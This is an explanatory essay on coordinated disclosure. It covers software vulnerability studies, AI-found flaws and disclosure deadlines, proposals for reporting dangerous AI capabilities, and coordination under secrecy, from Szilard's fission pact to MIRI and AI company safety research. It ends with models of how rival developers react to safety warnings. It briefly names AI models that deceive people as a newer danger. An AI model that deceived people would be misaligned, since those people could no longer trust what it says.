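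The main result is open to a similar doubt, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publicise. When the blog Shape of Code plotted the raw data, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The blog's explanation is that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. After trying to adjust for severity, the blogger concluded that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, and later raised this to 63%, but seems to have read the model backwards. In a model of this kind, a positive coefficient means that the patch arrives sooner, and the averaged coefficient for private disclosure was positive. The model also fitted the data poorly. The original result is more reliable, since a second public data set showed a consistent pattern, but it still depends on how well the study adjusted for the differences between public and private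 flaws.

### What publicity does for attackers

Nandkumar, Arora and Telang studied the harm that disclosure can do. They used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers on which attacks are easy to recognise because there are no legitimate users. They sampled traffic nine times between November 2002 and December 2003, for about a week each time, and matched it to 328 randomly chosen software flaws.

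To isolate the effect of publication, the study compared the change in attacks on newly published flaws with the change over the same period for flaws that stayed secret. By this measure, publication added about 0.74 attacks a day on each machine, while a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks by about 0.48 a day. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks rose by about 0.25 a day, though this could be chance. Attackers also seem to learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but 16 days when a patch came with it.

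The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws, and honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. When Nandkumar and colleagues used a different statistical method, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and patches appeared to increase attacks slightly. In their results, publishing a flaw before a patch exists attracts attackers whichever method is used.

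A patch also protects only the people who install it. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) covers 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, including web browsers and Adobe Reader, on 8.4 million computers over five years. When a working attack came out, the median share of vulnerable machines already patched was at most 14%. It typically took 45 days for half of the vulnerable machines to be patched.

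Security analysts reached the halfway point in 18 days and software developers in 24. This fits the idea that people who understand a danger act on it sooner, but analysts also have more practice at updating software and may have more to lose from a break-in.

Nappa and colleagues also found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The gap between the two programs' patches had a median of 11 days and reached 118. In the meantime, an attacker could study the first patch to learn how to attack the second program. This is a small, measurable example of jbash's worry about knowing whom to tell, because a finder can warn the right vendor, get a quick repair and still expose the users of another product that contains the same code.

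Publicity therefore speeds up the fix but increases the danger to everyone who doesn't yet have it. In theoretical work from 2004, Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that a well-chosen deadline for publication could push vendors to patch in time, and that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication was best.

### Flaws found by AI

In 2026, AI models began finding software flaws far faster than people could repair them. Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview and other models of its own to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The Decoder published the programme's totals as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on its public dashboard on 2 November.

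| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported privately to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports but patched only 12% of the flaws. Many of the reports were recent, which partly explains the low patch rate. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports, or 61%, still had no known patch more than five months later.

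Some of these reports were probably wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that they may include false alarms. Of the findings that outside security firms checked, 94% were real, though maintainers can reasonably decide not to fix a real flaw in code that attackers can hardly ever reach. These explanations may account for part of the gap, but the maintainers' workload seems to matter more. Anthropic said the bottleneck was a shortage of people to assess reports and to design and distribute patches. Techzine reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by then, compared with 6% of flaws of all kinds in May.

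A maintainer can therefore understand a warning, want to act on it and still not get round to it. Publicity would do less to get such a maintainer to act than it would with a company that has the engineers but has assigned them to other work.

Anthropic had also let some of its own deadlines pass. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company said it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline gives a vendor little reason to hurry if the finder doesn't enforce it.

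### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that searches for software flaws, had given vendors up to 90 days to produce a patch, plus another 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026 that the team would now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would cut its period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws it reports from January 2027.

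Both organisations gave much the same reason, which is that a flaw no longer stays private for long. If one AI model can find it, another probably can too, and Anthropic was already seeing more flaws rediscovered independently. Ninety days of silence made sense when the finder and the vendor were probably the only people who knew.

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold details of a flaw after a patch comes out. Silvanovich argued that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days only gave users "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes the full details, down from 45. Silvanovich's view fits better with what happened to Hyunwoo Kim's quiet repair to Linux, though a delay may still hold off attackers who lack the tools or patience to study patches.

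The vendors Project Zero consulted objected to a sudden change. They thought it would expose users while companies were still learning to patch faster. They also expected a strict deadline to make companies fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones reported by others. Finally, they thought a company that knew it could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change. All pressure through publicity can distort priorities in the way the vendors described, since they may respond first to whoever threatens them most effectively, even when someone else has found a worse problem.

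### A similar system for dangerous AI capabilities

In June 2024, O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed adapting this practice to AI under the name Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. A dual-use capability here is something an AI model can do that seriously threatens public safety but may also help defenders. For example, the ability to find flaws in software is useful both to criminals and to the people who run power stations.

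Under the proposal, a finder, who might work for an AI company or independently, reports the evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator passes the important reports to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and other private organisations, to give them as much time as possible to prepare before the public finds out. Congress would choose the coordinator and strengthen the rules on what companies must report. AI companies would set up a way to receive reports from outside researchers and plan their responses in advance.

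The proposal addresses two obstacles to private warnings about AI. Companies and researchers had several reasons not to tell the government what they knew, and no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers such as models that deceive people. jbash also objected that someone who finds a danger can't know whom to tell. A coordinator with a list of defenders would partly solve this problem, because the finder would only have to contact the coordinator.

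Deciding what belongs in a report would not be easy. Many of the experts O'Brien, Ee and Williams interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. If the rules are unclear, a company might report too little because it is unsure of its legal protection, or it might report everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator. The open-source maintainers' backlog shows how easily that could happen.

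O'Brien, Ee and Williams hoped to build on a reporting rule from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Parts of their idea have appeared elsewhere. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for AI developers to tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement to share information of this kind. That September, California passed a law requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. But that requirement mainly covers things that have already gone wrong, whereas O'Brien, Ee and Williams wanted defenders to hear about a capability before anyone misused it.

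### How far the comparison with software holds

A software vendor can usually reproduce a reported flaw, fix it and keep selling the product. The only remedy for a danger in AI development may be to delay a model or abandon a training method. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a patch whose losses are a thousandth of the harm it would prevent is worth making if that harm has a 0.1% chance of happening. The developer in that section needed a 25% chance before delaying a product. Software vendors often had conclusive evidence and a cheap remedy, yet they still acted faster once the flaw was public. An AI developer with weaker evidence and a more expensive remedy will probably do less in response to a private warning.

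The 12% patching rate is not a good guide to how AI developers will respond to warnings, though. The companies that train the largest models are rich and can assign engineers to check a serious warning, which a volunteer with 40 unread reports cannot do.

The software cases most like AI are the ones with no quick repair. Even organisations that believe in firm deadlines tend to relax them when acting on a warning is slow and expensive. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, and says it will still make them on rare occasions. Anthropic negotiates a separate schedule when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to a shared technical standard.

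O'Brien, Ee and Williams avoid much of this difficulty because they mostly ask defenders to act, and defenders already want to reduce the danger. In one of their scenarios, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure, without anyone having to give up the model. In another, an open-source tool for biological design becomes much better at helping people design pathogens. Governments can track its progress and gradually develop countermeasures, but these could take years, and people can keep using the tool in the meantime. The practice carries over from software most easily when someone other than the developer can remove the danger.

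The publication deadline is the hardest part of software disclosure to carry over to AI safety. Private reports to software vendors work in large part because the vendor knows that the finder is willing to publish. A researcher who believes that the reasons for a warning could help someone cause a catastrophe can't credibly threaten to release them, and the developer knows that. The researcher could announce that the developer had ignored a warning, but the public would have to judge the warning without knowing the reasons for it. The threat to publish would be more credible if other people were likely to discover the same thing within months, because secrecy would then protect the world only briefly. Project Zero and Anthropic now reason this way about software flaws, but they can count how often other people find the same flaws, and nobody has a comparable count for dangerous ideas about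 how to build AI.

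## How secrecy affects coordination among people who share a goal

A software maker can fix its own program whatever other companies do, but AI developers who believe a training method is dangerous may be unwilling to give it up alone, because they would fall behind and the danger would remain. Each developer needs to know whether the warning is true, and also what the others believe and intend to do.

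### Five developers and one warning

Suppose five developers use the same method, and each will pause only if it expects at least three of the other four to pause too. A researcher visits them one at a time, shows each the full reasons for pausing and asks it to keep quiet. The reasons convince all five that they should pause together. But as far as each developer knows, nobody else has heard the warning, so it expects the others to carry on, and none of the five pauses.

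Suppose the researcher tells each developer that the other four have heard the warning as well. Developer A then knows that B is worried, but not whether the researcher told B about the other meetings. If B thinks it is the only one with the warning, B will carry on, and the same goes for C, D and E. Because A can't rule this out, it carries on too. The researcher could then tell every developer that the others know about the meetings, but each would still not know whether the others had been told this too.

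Presenting the warning to all five developers in one room removes the doubt. Everyone hears it, sees the others hear it, and knows that the others have seen this, so the warning becomes common knowledge. Each developer can then reasonably expect the others to pause too. A pause still isn't certain, because if each expected the others to carry on, all five would carry on. The only stable outcomes are that everyone pauses or that nobody does, so the researcher would do well to ask for an answer before anyone leaves.

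Briefing five people together in confidence can create common knowledge among them while everyone else learns nothing. People who worry about leaks naturally tend to brief each person separately, so that no recipient can reveal who else knows, but then the recipients don't learn that the others know.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved a strict version of this point in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. Two generals on separate hills can win only by attacking together, and they communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes attacking at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The other sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses showed that under any correct plan the generals attack only when the attack is common knowledge, and that no number of messengers can make it common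 knowledge.

People settle for less than certainty. *Beyond unison*, a paper on how people make music together, describes a more practical standard than common knowledge, called common p-belief. Everyone thinks a fact has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks it at least that likely that the others do too, and so on. When p is close to 1, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge.

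By this standard, withholding reasons can harm a group more than a single listener. Suppose the researcher gives all five developers an unexplained warning in the same room. Each developer knows the others heard it but has to guess whether they believed it. Assume that the developers decide independently whether to believe the warning, and that a developer "expects" something when it considers that thing more likely than not.

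| Chance that any one developer believes the warning | Chance that at least three of the other four believe it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 95% |

If the full reasons would persuade 90% of developers, a persuaded developer can be 95% sure that enough others are persuaded too. If an unexplained warning would persuade 60%, a persuaded developer can be only 48% sure of this and does not pause. Nobody pauses, even though an average of three of the five developers believe the warning. The real difference may be smaller, because developers who all know the researcher's reputation will tend to reach the same verdict, and each can use its own verdict to help predict the others'.

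Experiments suggest that people cooperate more when information is common knowledge. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), participants could try a risky joint venture that paid off only if a partner joined in. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or each had learned them privately. The study comprised four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 90% of participants cooperated when the information was common knowledge, compared with just under half when they merely shared it. Unlike these participants, who had no reason to doubt the loudspeaker, a developer has many reasons to doubt an unexplained warning.

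Public events can also mislead. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found that people inferred unlimited layers of mutual understanding from publicly witnessed events, but sometimes overextended this inference or confused who knew what. A developer who hears a public warning might therefore overestimate how many others it has persuaded.

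### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1939 a few physicists faced the problem of coordinating to keep research secret. Scientists had just discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions for more than five years. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard had proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money because he had patented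 the idea, though he had done so to control how others used it.

Letters and cables between Szilard and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in 1939 record how the next attempt failed. Joliot-Curie led a team in Paris that was also studying fission. On 2 February Szilard wrote to him that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general", particularly in the hands of certain governments. But he made no definite request. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back publications, and that he would cable if they decided to. In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered a firmer letter, telling Joliot-Curie that nothing should be published if uranium turned out to emit neutrons.

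Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but agreed to abide by the majority when Szilard and Edward Teller pressed him to delay their papers. After Joliot-Curie's paper came out in France, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released, which would largely determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans stayed silent, since they could read his results and he couldn't read theirs.

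On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted it could work.

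Joliot-Curie answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported neutrons from uranium. Szilard replied that those reports concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. Joliot-Curie published anyway. In an April paper, his team estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, that paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

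Joliot-Curie refused even though he recognized the danger. In a letter to Szilard on 19 April, he wrote that he had certainly been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons and that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that to be effective it had to cover every laboratory likely to take up the question. Like one of the five developers, he accepted the warning but didn't expect enough others to join.

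The only reason he gave in that letter for refusing was the articles already in print. Weart, drawing on the team's later recollections, adds that the team feared losing credit for their discoveries and money for developing nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Both men had agreed to go along with it, but the team hadn't heard this from either of them.

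Joliot-Curie had a point about timing, since *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery, describes the idea that a bomb had come closer as common knowledge in 1939. Silence could have protected only the details. Szilard also could not ask a laboratory to hold back a result without explaining why it mattered, which spread some of the dangerous knowledge he was trying to contain. This did little harm in Paris, where the team already understood the danger. If a danger were less obvious, the recipient might learn what to look for from each request for silence.

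### What changed in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain soon stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists for the papers they gave up, because they had not yet made their names. The government committee responsible for uranium did almost nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

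Fermi then helped to show that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to agree. Later in 1940 German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Keeping it secret hurt adversaries more than allies, since the Americans who needed the figure had it.

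General censorship began in June 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit asked the editors of scientific journals to send papers related to fission to a committee of physicists. The committee would let harmless papers be published and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

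By then German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army. American physicists could see why secrecy mattered, and could see that their colleagues saw it too. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's plan was also easier to carry out than Szilard's, because it needed only some editors and leading scientists to agree, rather than every laboratory. The French and British had already stopped publishing, so Breit did not have to persuade anyone in Paris.

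### People whom a list leaves out

Breit's committee also dealt with a problem that Szilard's network had missed. In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner didn't realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported carrying out the first and most essential step of that route.

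McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and hadn't seen the connection with fission, so they were not defying anyone. Szilard's contacts had shown an interest in neutrons from fission, so the two men had no obvious place among them. Lawrence, at the same university, had probably heard about the secrecy plan more than a year earlier, but that didn't help.

There is strong support for jbash's claim that a warner cannot know whom to tell. A need-to-know list reflects what its author understood about the danger when they wrote it, and a new result can suddenly make someone else relevant. That person can't ask to be added because they don't know that their work matters.

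Breit avoided this problem by checking papers instead of choosing people. An editor could notice a dangerous paper even if its author didn't know of the danger. AI research has no equivalent checkpoint. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* noted that researchers routinely post their papers in an open online repository before anyone reviews them.

### MIRI's closed research

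MIRI tried secrecy inside a community that broadly shared its goal. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained that MIRI would keep results internal by default and share them mainly when it expected a specific benefit to safety (Soares, 2018). The policy, called nondisclosed-by-default, covered a new project to find foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than the usual approach, in which a computer adjusts a network little by little until it performs well.

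Soares could not tell whether MIRI's research, if it succeeded, would also help people build more powerful AI. Some ideas are like interval arithmetic, which makes calculations more trustworthy by tracking the largest possible error. It doesn't make computers any faster, so there is no danger in spreading it. Other ideas are like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of methods that can. Because it was very hard to know in advance which kind MIRI would find, Soares favoured delaying publication, potentially for a very long time.

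Another reason for secrecy was to help the researchers think. Soares reported that many of them, Soares included, flinched away from ideas whose dangers they had not had time to consider. MIRI then tried retreats and rooms where it was common knowledge that nobody would share anything said there. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. This is only their own impression, but it counts against jbash's view that secrecy slows the people who practise it.

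Soares also thought MIRI's early ideas were too confused to be much use to others, and wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence the wider field at that time. MIRI therefore had less to lose from secrecy than a group that aims to change what developers do.

Soares listed the losses MIRI expected from secrecy: more difficulty attracting researchers and donors, less scientific feedback, less help for researchers elsewhere, and the social and practical burdens of keeping secrets. He thought MIRI could offset some of the damage to recruitment but would probably bear most of the other losses in full. He also saw that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to duplicate it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's move to secrecy was useful if only because it "generates data for the community"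 about its consequences.

Supporters thought MIRI's secrecy policy was looser than it sounded. One wrote that if everyone on a project thought a result should obviously be public, MIRI should publish it without any bureaucracy. The policy was meant to free researchers from pressure to decide too early whether to publish. A critic considering which organisations deserved donations replied, in effect, that outsiders couldn't tell whether researchers had important secrets, had failed to produce anything publishable, or enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets.

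Another supporter argued that outsiders were losing little, because academia and industry had mostly ignored MIRI's work even when it was open, and only a few forum users had engaged with it closely. Someone else in the discussion recalled that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had given MIRI a substantial grant after liking its paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The supporter agreed, adding that the funder had thought poorly of MIRI's work before that paper. For this reason, the supporter wanted MIRI to keep publishing a few clear results.

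Later critics complained that nobody could find out what MIRI had tried. One wrote that outsiders could neither check MIRI's conclusions nor learn from its mistakes, because they did not know which approaches had failed or why. The critic also suspected that people kept unusual ideas to themselves because they assumed MIRI had already tried them and never written up the failure. The critic was guessing at other people's motives, but an organisation that doesn't publish its work can't easily correct such a guess.

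### Whether secrecy caused the failure

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether it had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He also felt the work had been moving too slowly.

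Soares did not list secrecy among the causes of the project's failure, but it could still have contributed, because an outside critic might have spotted a mistake in the theory or in how MIRI was pursuing it. However, ambitious research often fails when done publicly too, and few outsiders had offered MIRI detailed criticism when they had the chance. Nobody ran the same project in public for comparison, so its failure is weak evidence that secrecy makes research worse.

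MIRI also still had money and staff in 2020, although jbash expected both to disappear over time. It had planned to hire around ten research staff in the two years to the end of 2019, and its research team grew by eight. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million and decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser, partly because support was so strong. But more than two thirds of the money came from Open Philanthropy. A large funder can ask questions in private that a small donor can't, so the total is weak evidence that many people will pay for research they cannot inspect.

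Whatever caused the project to fail, secrecy made the failure less useful to others who shared MIRI's goal. A researcher who publishes a dead end saves others from repeating it, or lets them notice where it went wrong. MIRI announced that the project had failed and roughly what it had been trying to do, and some of its staff still had hope for the theory behind it. But outsiders could not judge whether that hope was reasonable or try to rescue the work.

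### Safety research inside AI companies

AI companies also keep safety research private, and they have commercial motives that MIRI, a nonprofit, did not. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gathers accounts from current and former employees. Its author was confident that leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and thought innocent explanations might well account for it. For example, writing a good paper takes time, and some safety results would also help people build more capable models.

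The post uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important research for commercial gain. A company might do this in the hope of being the only one ready when regulations tighten, or to keep critics from learning about a safety technique it has found but considers too expensive to use.

People who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of how openly it publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that most of its research on existential risks was published, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to those risks. They may all be right, since they were describing different projects and kinds of research. At Anthropic, a senior researcher told the post's author that staff were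 generally very free to publish but had to weigh the time it took. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers it considered strategic.

Secrecy forces outside researchers to guess what the companies are doing. They may spend a year repeating something a company has already finished, or avoid an obvious question because they assume a company is working on it, and if everyone assumes this, nobody does the work. Repetition can still be useful, since a second team may discover that a result holds for only one company's models. A former OpenAI employee says that news of breakthroughs also spreads informally, but the post's author doubts that it reaches laboratories in China.

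Publication rules can affect which research people do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites a former OpenAI employee who said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. Researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should start the project. People at MIRI said they thought more freely once they stopped expecting to publish, whereas people at OpenAI still wanted to publish and avoided topics that might not be approved.

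A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than discussion of its downsides. If so, outsiders can't treat OpenAI's published papers as a fair sample of what the company knows.

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) describes four types of practice that companies can use to obstruct information about risk. A company can influence which studies take place, restrict who sees the results, shape how far people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk. Withholding a paper is only one form of obstruction. A company that never runs an experiment has no results to leak or to share with a confidential partner. Ezell and Bucknall's evidence comes from the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, so it shows that companies have done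 such things but not how often AI companies do them. Their proposed remedies include protecting whistleblowers, limiting confidentiality and requiring companies to run certain experiments.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also uses the tobacco comparison, and warns that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. It notes that AI developers know the most about their own models' risks. Outsiders who want to coordinate with them therefore depend on what the developers choose to share.

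Under the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* found no public evidence that they also promised to share their safety methods. The companies could therefore all learn of a danger that only one of them knows how to reduce.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote that channels for sharing information about AI risks need a precise scope to work. A precise scope should help companies know what to report and avoid sharing secrets unnecessarily. But it has the same weakness as Szilard's contacts, because a company may leave out a result whose importance nobody has yet recognised.

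## How rival developers respond to a safety warning

AI developers compete for the same customers, so a developer that receives a safety warning from a rival may suspect the rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. Or it may believe the warning and conclude that the rival must have an unusually advanced model to have run into such a danger, which is a reason to speed up. Better evidence can remove the suspicion, but the developer would still have reason to think the rival is ahead.

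In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. But Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, took the danger seriously and said that China must build its own equivalent, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*.

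### When a rival suspects exaggeration

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents suspicion between competitors as an overlooked reason for delay in dealing with catastrophic risks. In the model, two developers each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

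Both developers can end up in what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis usually means that a system stays in its old state after conditions change. In this trap, each developer fears losing its place in the race, so it requires too high a level of risk before it will act, and even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action.

Suppose the developer from earlier examples, which delays a product at a 25% chance of danger, would lose customers to its rival if it delayed alone, and that this further loss would be half as large as the harm. Its threshold for delaying alone then rises from 25% to 75%. If both developers have checked the reasons for a warning and put the chance of danger at 68%, they would both gain by delaying together, but neither will delay alone. The example favours delaying alone, since it assumes that one developer's delay would remove the danger even if the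 other carried on.

The paper also finds that a developer can undermine trust in shared evidence by selectively disclosing results to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a dangerous model fails any given safety test 60% of the time and a harmless one fails 5% of the time. If a competitor runs one test and reports a failure, the likelihood ratio is 12, and a rival that initially put the chance that the model is dangerous at 5% should raise its estimate to about 39%. But if the competitor may have run ten tests and reported only a failure, the rival has learned much less. A harmless model would fail at least one of ten tests 40% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.5, and the rival's estimate should rise to about 12%. If the full record showed nine passes and one failure, it would be strong evidence that the model was harmless.

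A competitor can cause this problem without lying, and an honest one suffers from it too, because the rival can't see how many tests the competitor ran. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. A rival that can run the same tests on a similar model of its own doesn't have to wonder what the competitor left out.

Competitors are unlikely to trust a warning that comes without reasons. Withholding those reasons seems to achieve least when the rival has a similar model. That rival can probably check the warning more easily than anyone else, and it may learn little from the dangerous details because it was about to discover them anyway. A developer two years behind can't run the tests and would learn the most from the reasons. It may also be the most suspicious, because the developers ahead of it would benefit if it stopped.

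### Why a believed warning may not slow the race

A rival that believes a warning still has to decide whether slowing down is in its interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In the model, there is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk grows as the company gets further ahead of safety research.

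Both companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leading company holds back until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies may settle into either pattern. A warning that raised both companies' estimates of the risk could therefore make restraint possible, even if they cared only about profit.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that many people expect would frighten developers into cooperating. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, so a developer that becomes more worried still feels almost as much pressure to deploy first. A warning shot can even accelerate the race if developers think they are safer than their rivals, because greater danger makes them more eager to keep the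 technology out of less careful hands. The paper predicts that a warning shot will work only if it changes what developers stand to gain or lose, for example by leading to legal liability for the harm they cause.

Much of the difference between these papers comes from what a company gets for finishing second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company that is behind keeps earning money until a disaster happens, so it has income to protect. If second place is worth almost nothing, the company that is behind has little to lose by taking risks.

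Fudenberg and Koh also found that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. A company that secretly resumes racing can build a large lead if its rival notices a year later, but only a small one if the rival notices within a week. Companies therefore have more reason to keep their word when they can see each other's progress.

More openness doesn't always help, though, and a little more between distrustful rivals could be worse than none. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper about companies that can stop for good, varies how quickly each company can see that the other has stopped and how strongly it believes that the other is rational. When that belief is weak, the companies always race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels, they might stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then remove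 the chance of an early stop, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, an early stop becomes possible again.

### When a rival learns that the sender is ahead

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states racing to use a dangerous military technology and found that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. In the version published in 2024, they cite earlier work on both effects. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the race.

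Ding's model includes a developer that may have found a danger (the sender), a rival developer that can still catch up, and defenders, such as software companies, that can repair the affected programs.

The sender moves first. It privately learns whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its own research is advanced, and how much preparing a warning would cost. Preparation might include paying for an outside check or removing details that attackers could use. The sender then either warns publicly or stays silent, and it can warn only if it has evidence. If defenders see a warning, they take protective measures. The rival sees only whether there was a warning, and then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, perhaps by training its next model sooner.

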